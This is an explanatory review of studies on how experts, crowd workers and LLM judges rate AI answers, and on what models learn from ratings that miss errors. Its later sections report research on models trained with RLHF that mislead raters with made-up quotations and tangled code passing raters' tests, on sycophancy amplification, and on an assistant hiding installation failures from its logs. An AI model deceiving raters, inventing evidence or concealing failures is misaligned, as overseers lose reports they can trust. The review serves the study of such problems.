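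### Rating whole answers or single sentences

In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to rate 300 answers to 100 questions from users of a health app. A physician, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 had each answered every question. Three of the six physicians rated each answer on correctness (whether it matches current medical knowledge), relevance (whether it addresses the question) and whether it communicates risks. They rated answers as a whole and also sentence by sentence, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer.

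The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. They scored the sentence ratings both separately and combined into a single verdict on the answer.

| Dimension | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence (two ways of scoring) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90, 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32, 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43, 0.27 |

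One patient's question shows why the best unit of rating depends on the dimension. The patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. All three answers addressed both points, so each is plainly relevant as a whole. The physician's answer also mentions that the drug is a form of vitamin A. Another physician can check that claim on its own, but could reasonably consider it relevant or irrelevant. Risks are hard to judge from either whole answers or single sentences, because a physician has to think of the warnings that an answer should have included.

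The high agreement on correctness partly reflects how rarely the physicians objected. In the sentence-by-sentence ratings, average correctness was between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 for all three sources of answers. Two raters who each approved 97% of sentences at random and rejected the rest would agree 94% of the time. With three options, that gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.91. The physicians' kappa of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that they agreed on which sentences were wrong.

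Ratings of whole answers for correctness may also have reflected something other than truth. The physician-written answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when rated as a whole but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters scored the whole answers lower because they were shorter than the LLMs' answers. The short answers may also have left out something important, which sentence-by-sentence ratings can't detect.

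Rating six sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Rating only three took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results still correlated above 0.8 with those from six. That may be enough to compare two systems, but it is a poor way to check an individual answer. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random three will include it only 38% of the time.

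### Apologies, claims and required facts

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond when users dispute their answers. Two expert coders independently labelled 100 responses. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a response contained an explicit apology (kappa 0.91), but only moderately on what happened to the disputed claim (0.54) and what kind of support the chatbot offered for its position (0.52).

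An apology usually contains a word such as "sorry", but to code the claim, the experts had to decide whether the chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced it. If a chatbot first says that a medicine is safe and then, when challenged, says that it is "generally safe for most adults", one coder may see the same claim worded more carefully and another may see a modified claim. Kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced". Unclear boundaries between neighbouring categories therefore caused part of the disagreement, but agreement was still well below that on apologies.

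Experts can also agree closely about technical content if they know exactly what to look for. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI research reports, PhD-level annotators judged whether a report stated a particular piece of required knowledge fully, partially or not at all. Their kappa was 0.84 across 3,695 judgments. The benchmark's criteria already specified what a good report should contain, so the annotators did not have to decide that themselves.

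*FrontierFinance* (2026) found a similar contrast in experts' grades for financial models built by AI. Graders' scores had a correlation of 0.99. When graders disagreed, it was mostly about whether someone else could verify, maintain and rely on the model, and rarely about whether the numbers were correct. The correlation could be this high even if one grader was consistently stricter than the others.

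### Agreement in medicine and other professions

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical AI, includes physicians' verdicts on whether responses meet given criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were positive, chance alone would produce agreement about 65% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.36.

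OpenAI puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, which looks inconsistent with unanimity on 77.5% of cases. The range probably refers to macro F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally even though unmet ones are rarer.

The physicians' rate of disagreement varied only modestly with what they were judging. They disagreed on 30% of cases about whether a response sought missing context, 26% of cases about emergency referrals, and 19% of cases about hedging (how a response expresses uncertainty).

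Professionals in other fields also disagree often. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from 44 occupations compared unlabeled work by AI models and human professionals. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. A tie from one grader and a winner from the other counts as half an agreement. The percentages are not corrected for chance, so two graders who always picked a winner at random would reach 50%.

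Haste is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders made one overall choice based on correctness, style, format and relevance. Two accountants may agree that one report has a better layout and the other has fewer mistakes, yet choose different reports. Patwardhan and colleagues do not report agreement on the separate dimensions, so we can't tell from the 71% which ones the graders disagreed on.

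Breaking the work into separate requirements does not guarantee high agreement. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four trained military planners graded AI-written briefs against pass-or-fail requirements. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42, and they split two against two on 26 of 190 verdicts. Some requirements called for interpretation, such as whether a brief "surfaces the tension" between protecting civilians and planning for regime change. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), lawyers, law graduates and law students judged whether technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.65.

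### Why experts disagree

Missing information is the best-supported cause of disagreement in HealthBench. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where it involved no uncertainty and 13.4% where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. Perhaps physicians can agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unsettled, but picture different patients when a question doesn't mention the patient's age or whether she is pregnant.

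Most of the disagreement among physicians remains unexplained. The type of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The wording of the criteria, including how far they called for value judgments, accounted for about 1%. Differences in individual physicians' leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Physicians may still differ in professional judgment, because two equally lenient physicians can approve different responses.

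Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual experts judge inconsistently. No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, but those in *CQA-EVAL* rated six answers again at the end of the study. When rating whole answers, they repeated their earlier rating of correctness 97% of the time, but of risks only 47%. Six answers are too few for firm conclusions, but the low figure for risks suggests that some of the disagreement about them comes from unstable judgments rather than settled differences of opinion.

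Confusing criteria are easier to fix. In *MA-Bench*, some requirements described mistakes, so a brief "passed" if it made the mistake. Graders agreed less on these items, and their notes suggest that the reversed wording was the cause. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 items with reversed wording.

Clearer wording helps less when experts understand a criterion but hold different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health messages on eight dimensions, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly a response states the AI's limits) to 0.30 for active listening, and was 0.20 for both correctness and empathy. SummEval's experts had agreed more about facts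 than about relevance, but they could check each summary against an article. The psychiatrists had no such text to check correctness against, and one of them said that there is no objective test for a good response.

Interviews explained the disagreement about boundaries. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the second psychiatrist gave a response 4 out of 5, the first gave it 2, so the average of 3 represents neither psychiatrist's view.

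The researchers could probably raise agreement by asking whether the response includes a reminder that it comes from an AI, but the psychiatrists would still disagree about whether it needs one. The panel had only three members, all trained in the United States, so it cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

### Experts checking an AI judge

Experts can also miss errors they are able to verify. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recruited 12 people with teaching experience from Taiwanese universities to rate 12 teaching videos on ten dimensions, from factual accuracy to pacing. The experts first rated the videos on their own, and their ratings had an alpha of 0.38. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings.

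The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with scores at least two points higher or lower. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. Their analysis covered 26 planted errors that the experts could verify from the video. On average, experts disagreed with the planted score 44% of the time and with the AI's sound scores 10%. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

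The experts revised only 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error in the AI's score. Keeping the original rating is often the right response to a bad suggestion, but the experts revised even fewer of their ratings, 17%, when the AI's score was sound.

Agreement rose to 0.50 in the second round, but this is weak evidence of better judgment because everyone had seen the same AI suggestions. On items without planted errors, the average error of the ratings also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the researcher who set the reference scores had consulted the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' combined first-round ratings, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No comparison group rated the videos twice without AI help, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

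In the first round, all 12 experts accepted an explanation in one video as essentially correct even though it contained an error. The narrator said that DNA replicates during prophase I of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but replication happens earlier, during interphase. One expert commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge the explanation. The AI judge caught the mistake. The experts' teaching experience qualified them to rate explanations, but they did not necessarily know enough cell biology to check this one.

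### When a majority is a fair reference

A majority vote works well if a question has a right answer, each expert is likely to find it, and their mistakes are independent. If physicians each judged 87% of yes-or-no cases correctly, two of them would disagree on about 23% of cases, close to the rate in HealthBench, but a majority of three would be right 95% of the time. So experts can disagree often and still produce a good reference label, provided there are enough of them. Such a vote is rarely possible in HealthBench, because 94% of its cases have only two graders.

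Adding experts helps much less if they share a gap in their knowledge, as the vote on meiosis shows. For factual claims, a panel needs specialists in the exact subject, or a source that settles the matter. If the question leaves out something the experts need to know, such as a patient's other medicines, the majority answer mostly reflects what they assumed. They should be able to answer "it depends".

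For a dimension such as boundaries, the majority verdict depends on who is on the panel. If two of three psychiatrists require an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI, most responses without one will fail. If one of those two were replaced by a colleague who accepts a referral to professional help instead, many of the same responses would pass. A developer can reasonably adopt either standard, but a rater who follows the other one has not made a mistake.

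## On which dimensions do LLM judges do better than people?

LLM judges match expert ratings far better than crowd workers do on coherence, relevance and factual consistency. Neither group matches the experts on fluency. In the most direct comparison, Haldar and colleagues had two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, score the summaries in *SummEval*. They compared the models' scores and the crowd workers' median scores with the median score of the three experts.

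On consistency with the article, alpha was 0.65 for Gemma and 0.55 for Qwen, but −0.35 for the crowd. On coherence and relevance, it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for the two LLM judges and close to zero for the crowd. On fluency, it was below zero for all three.

Alpha also falls when two groups use different parts of the scale, so the crowd's −0.35 doesn't mean that workers preferred inaccurate summaries. The workers' most common score was 4 on every dimension, while the experts' consistency scores were mostly at the top. But scale use can't fully explain the disagreement, because Narayanan's reanalysis found almost no correlation between the crowd's overall scores and the experts'.

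The judges also showed less of a halo effect than the crowd. Alpha between a judge's scores on different dimensions averaged 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, close to the experts' figure and far below the crowd's. But the judges did not group the dimensions as the experts did. The experts tended to score consistency and fluency similarly (0.43), while Gemma tended to give them different scores (−0.42).

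### Low scores for fluent summaries

The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, so a judge that gave every summary a 5 would have matched the median 86% of the time. Gemma matched it 13% of the time and Qwen 25%. When they didn't match, their scores were usually lower than the experts'.

Alpha can be negative even if a judge ranks summaries in the right order. Suppose the experts give five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The ranking is identical, but alpha for numerical scores is −0.55. A milder version of this happened here, where both judges' fluency scores, before rounding, had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.25 and 0.30).

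The instructions may have caused some of the harshness. They defined a fluent summary as one without formatting problems or capitalization errors, but *SummEval*'s summaries are all in lower case. A judge that applies the definition literally will mark down almost every summary, while the experts apparently ignored the missing capitals.

Haldar and colleagues also examined the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally before it produces an answer. They trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the experts' ratings from a few dozen features of these activations. They used 1,280 summaries to train the probe and the other 320 to test it.

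| Prediction of expert fluency ratings | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's stated score | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| The judge's probabilities for scores 1 to 5, fitted to expert ratings | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| The judge's activations, fitted to expert ratings | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The middle row matters because a probe trained on expert ratings learns how experts use the scale, which the judge was never told. Fitting the judge's output in the same way closed most of the gap, which means that much of the judge's failure came from using the scale differently from the experts. The remaining difference suggests that the judge's activations contain information about fluency that its stated score loses. It doesn't show that the judge uses this information, and the probe may have benefited from being trained and tested on summaries by the same systems.

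Refitting the output is not a general cure. On the other three dimensions, it lowered agreement with the experts in four of six cases.

### Too strict or too lenient

Newer judges have the same problem with scales. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, cheap LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine sets of human ratings. It also tested two "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and report probabilities without writing an explanation. On essays by English learners, human raters gave scores in the top two levels 36% of the time. The three LLM judges and Jev, one of the decision models, did so at most 4% of the time.

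On most of the other material, the judges did about as well as a person. The researchers used kappa to compare the judges' average agreement with the human consensus to a single rater's agreement with the other raters. They could do this for six sets. The judges were slightly ahead on four, including chatbot dialogues and long answers to questions, slightly behind on one set of dialogues, and far behind on the essays (0.18 versus 0.50).

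Some of these human ratings are a weak test of judging skill. On HelpSteer2, a rule that ignored the response matched 60% of the human scores exactly, more than any of the three LLM judges. On the Reddit answers that Kamoda and colleagues collected, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a person had written the answer was right 68% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

LLM judges are too lenient on other tasks. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that they often rate documents as more relevant to a search query than people do, and are over 95% confident in yes-or-no judgments even when wrong. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges gave too much credit to students' math solutions that looked plausible or reached the right endpoint. As with fluency, a judge can notice a flaw and still give a bad score. In two of the cases the paper describes, the judge named the student's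 key error but scored the solution too high.

LLM judges were already better on some dimensions than others in 2024. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a new collection of 20 datasets of human ratings. GPT-4o matched the human consensus on generated recipes better than a typical single rater did (a correlation of 0.78 versus 0.65). It did about as well as a rater at judging whether summaries were faithful to their articles (kappa of 0.72 versus 0.74), but much worse at judging replies in conversations about general topics (0.26 versus 0.56). No model was good at judging how engaging a text was.

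GPT-4o's kappa was negative on the safety of chatbot conversations, partly because of safety training. Models often refused to judge such material or gave explanations instead, and the researchers replaced unusable answers with random ones.

In JUDGE-BENCH, the models' scores correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts', the reverse of the result on *SummEval*. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features. But experts and non-experts mostly judged different datasets in JUDGE-BENCH, so the texts may account for the difference. Haldar and colleagues' comparison is fairer because both groups rated the same summaries, but it covers only one kind of text.

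### Correctness

Matching people's ratings does not show that a judge can recognize a correct answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) therefore tests judges on pairs of responses, one objectively correct and one incorrect, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Judges have since improved a lot. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) cites an accuracy of 78.6% for Jev, where guessing would give about 50%.

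*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by offering four responses, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows results for two LLM judges from mid-2025 and the reward model with the best overall score.

| What separates the best response | Who or what set the right answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
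| It is factually accurate | Two LLMs that agreed | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| It obeys an exact instruction | A program | 62% | 42% | 66% |
| Its mathematics is correct | Majority vote, then a manual check | 90% | 75% | 78% |
| It handles a risky request properly | Rubrics and human annotators | 88% | 90% | 97% |
| It stays on topic | The way the responses were generated | 81% | 86% | 98% |

The LLM judges did worst at checking whether responses followed exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", which a patient person can check by reading and a short program can check instantly. The factual results are less trustworthy than the others because two LLMs supplied the labels. If both made the same factual error, a judge that also made it would be marked correct. No people took the test, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

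In some technical fields, LLM judges' grades are close to those of experts. For *QuArch* (2025), 11 specialists in computer architecture and hardware design graded 925 written answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their consensus 89.4% of the time. The specialists agreed with each other 90.9% of the time, but this figure counts two grades as a disagreement only when one is "correct" and the other is "incorrect". In *BizSage* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for business research correlated above 0.75 on every dimension with the average scores of five raters with doctoral-level training. The correlations were strongest for relevance and grounding in sources.

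Results in health and law are less encouraging. Szymanski and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 chose the same response as dietitians 68% of the time and the same response as mental-health professionals 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, call this agreement only moderate and note that the study had just 25 questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that an LLM's grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the examining committee's.

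### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions it would get wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions in mathematics and reasoning. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for nine months. The tenant pays $3,000 when the lease begins and $9,000 at the end of each year. The correct expense is $7,875, because the total cost is spread evenly over the lease. A judge that can't apply this rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount paid in those nine months.

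Six models answered the questions, and experts marked the answers right or wrong. Five of the models then served as judges and had to pick the correct answer from each pair. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, for two of these judges, GPT-4o and Microsoft's smaller Phi 4.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
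|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a correct reference answer, the judges were unreliable on exactly the questions they could not answer themselves. The non-experts' results on GPQA suggest that ordinary raters have the same weakness. Current models can answer many more technical questions than GPT-4o could, and far more than a typical crowd worker can, so they can probably grade more of them too. But a judge is often about as capable as the model it grades, and the two will tend to fail on the same questions. The judges in this study were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

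A reference answer helps only if it is right. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa when marking single answers was 0.69 with a human-written reference and 0.46 with none. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers made the reference subtly wrong. They also checked 40 GPT-4-written references in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. Experts don't have to write every reference themselves, however, because GPT-4o answers that people had verified worked nearly as well as human-written references (0.61).

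References can also make judges too strict. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), judges given the solution accepted wrong answers 85% less often, but they rejected acceptable answers 12 times, up from 9. Some questions had a range of reasonable answers, and the judges expected a single one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges working only from references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

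In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers, often because they were correct but not specific enough, and wrongly accepted only 0.9%. Two of the researchers had graded the answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents, and they agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88. The researchers attribute this agreement to the materials, which they say made specialist legal knowledge unnecessary.

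A detailed rubric can help in a similar way when there is no single right answer. In *FrontierFinance*, giving the LLM judge a rubric raised its correlation with expert grades of financial models from 0.20 to 0.63.

### Checking facts with a search engine

An LLM judge can also look for evidence. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford University introduced SAFE, in which an LLM splits a long response into individual facts, searches Google for each one and decides whether the results support it. SAFE agreed with crowd workers' existing verdicts on 72% of about 16,000 facts. When the researchers checked 100 of the disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 and the workers in 19.

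This is good evidence that a model with search can beat crowd workers at checking facts, but it is weak evidence about the 72% on which they agreed, since both could be wrong. The workers also consulted Wikipedia rather than the whole web, so part of SAFE's advantage came from better sources. No specialists took part. Most of the evidence since then comes from judges given a reference answer or a document, which is an easier task than finding the right source.

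### Why agreement can hide errors

If crowd workers miss errors, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will miss the same ones. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are false and the workers catch only 5. A judge that copies their verdicts also catches only those 5, while another judge catches 18, including the same 5, but wrongly rejects 2 true answers.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the workers | 100% | 85% |
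| False answers caught | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 85% | 96% |

A developer who selects the judge that agrees best with the workers will choose the worse one. Training can create the same problem, because judges trained on human ratings inherit their biases and inconsistencies (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Bavaresco and colleagues warn that people and models may agree simply because they have similar biases.

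Agreement among several LLM judges is also weak evidence that they are right, because they tend to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven sets that used graded scales. They then checked three LLM judges' verdicts on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each set. Of these 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors almost as often. Combining the judges' verdicts did not significantly improve on the best single judge.

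Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because people disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 items that several of them had rated. But the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that LLM judges scored more consistently than human examiners did. Three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 points, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it omitted the decisive legal provision. The LLM judges also identified the omission but treated it as a minor fault, and their agreement doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

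LLM judges also repeat their own ratings more reliably than people do. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts rated a chemistry assistant's answers. On five repeated questions, the experts' kappa with their own earlier ratings averaged 0.69. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had kappas above 0.9 across three runs.

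Whether that steadiness is useful depends on the dimension. The experts agreed fairly well on completeness (0.63), but poorly on relevance, clear structure and whether the assistant stayed within its role (0.12 to 0.27). One expert marked 1 of 30 answers as falling short on role, and another marked 13. Showing the best judge some examples of expert ratings raised its overall agreement with the expert majority from 0.80 to 0.86, but that majority is a weak reference on the dimensions where the experts disagreed.

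### Crowd workers, experts and LLM judges compared

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. As before, figures are comparable only within a row. Where a row has two LLM figures, they come from different judges unless otherwise noted.

| Dimension | Study and measure | Crowd or lay raters | Experts | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Haldar and colleagues, alpha with experts | −0.39 | 0.57 | −0.38, −0.19 |
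| Coherence | Same | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.52, 0.56 |
| Relevance | Same | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.47, 0.51 |
| Consistency with a source | Same | −0.35 | 0.75 | 0.65, 0.55 |
| Empathic communication | Kumar and colleagues, median kappa with experts | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Endorsing the user's view | Chi and colleagues, kappa with experts | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.63, 0.65 |
| Major factual errors, planted | Wu and Aji, win rate of the correct answer on accuracy | 54% | 78% | 91% |
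| Individual facts | SAFE, share correct where crowd and LLM disagreed | 19% | Not tested | 76% |
| Correctness in computer architecture | *QuArch*, agreement | Not tested | 91% | 89% |
| Correctness on questions GPT-4o could not answer | Krumdick and colleagues, kappa with experts | Not tested | Set the reference | 0.30 alone, 0.83 with a reference |
| Medical correctness | Shekar and colleagues, average of sensitivity and specificity | 54% | Set the reference | Not tested |
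| Obeying exact instructions | Malik and colleagues, accuracy | Not tested | Not tested | 62%, 42% |

In the first six rows, a slight lead over the experts doesn't mean that an LLM judged better, because the studies compared LLM judges with combined expert ratings, which are less noisy than individual ones. The largest gap in the evidence concerns correctness in specialist fields. None of these studies had lay raters, experts and current LLM judges assess the same medical, legal or technical answers against independently established facts.

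## What does a model learn from ratings that miss errors?

Training on ratings makes highly rated responses more likely, and a false statement that raters approve gets as much reward as a true one. Errors that raters miss therefore change how the model responds. When developers use ratings only to compare two finished models, missed errors make the comparison less accurate but don't change the models.

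Suppose one in 100 of a chatbot's responses is wrong in a way that makes raters prefer it to any correct response. Someone who evaluates the chatbot on single responses will see such a response 1% of the time. If developers generate 100 responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest rating, they will keep one of these wrong responses 63% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a similar effect for RLHF. In an idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it 20% of the time before training. If raters prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons, the reward model scores it about 0.41 higher, and training multiplies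 the odds of agreement by 1.5^β.

| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if raters prefer it 60% of the time | Agreement if raters prefer it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

In the right-hand column, raters make the wrong choice in 40% of comparisons, yet the model almost stops agreeing with the false belief. Frequent mistakes therefore teach a model falsehoods only if they favour one kind of response, as they do when raters prefer confident or well-referenced answers. The example assumes that all responses that agree with the belief get the same reward. If a few of them get extremely high rewards, strong training can increase agreement even when corrections get higher rewards on average.

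### Training a model on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that passed all the tests for a benchmark problem, 34 on average.

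For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward predicted people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

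The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. The programming raters were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the answers came from a model before or after RLHF.

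| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval of answers | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' accuracy, before and after | 57.1%, 41.5% | 59.2%, 51.8% | 68.7%, 54.3% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 percentage points for programming, though the paper's abstract writes these figures with percent signs. For both tasks, this means raters approved about 60% more of the wrong answers than before. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong does not explain the rise.

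With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. Approval rose much less than the error rate did, which implies that raters also rejected more correct answers. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because raters on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after training, and raters on the programming task spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

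### What the misleading answers looked like

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending answer A and ended by supporting answer B. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their logical gaps were harder to see. It also invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. In other cases, it quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so raters who looked up the quotation would find it.

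In programming, the later model's faulty programs often passed every test raters wrote. One passed four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. If the rater's tests had been a random sample of the benchmark's, that would happen about once in 200 times. The programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled conditions, so raters relied more on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

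Training could produce this without any intention to deceive, just by making certain kinds of argument or program more common because they earned more reward.

### A failed replication

Much of this might not happen in ordinary RLHF, because the reading experiment gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran part of the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that neither reward model received the passage, so neither could distinguish a true answer from a plausible one. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to settle the question in 86% to 89% of cases. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of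 the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement.

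They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming training. But they found that about a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and that a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Wen told them that the passage was deliberately withheld from the reward model, because people short of time cannot check a long text either.

That is a reasonable way to represent a rater who cannot check a claim, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model being trained. A chatbot that knows the right answer can often earn approval by giving it. The original experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the reward does not distinguish true answers from false ones and the model has no way to find the true answer. Under those conditions, a model can learn to persuade people who have the source in front of them.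 The experiment does not show how often ordinary training creates those conditions.

### When raters see only part of what happened

More time does not help a rater who never sees the relevant evidence. AI agents increasingly search the web and run commands out of the user's sight, and the user rates only the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees an observation, such as a log file, estimates how likely each possible sequence of events is, and gives a rating based on the expected value across them. RLHF then favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best behaviour.

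They define two ways in which this goes wrong, each relative to the behaviour that would truly be best:

- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the results by more, and the behaviour looks better to them.
- Overjustification: raters underestimate the results by less, but the true value of the results falls.

In one of their examples of inflation, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried. The expected value is −0.6, so hiding a failure earns a much better rating than showing it. Hiding would earn a worse rating only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

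Overjustification comes from raters who are too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation normally prints nothing and is worth 5, while one that prints a long log is worth 4 because the user has to scroll through it. If the rater thinks silence means success only half the time, the silent installation looks worth 2.5, so the assistant learns to print the log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves the supervisor well informed but with no time to discuss what to do next.

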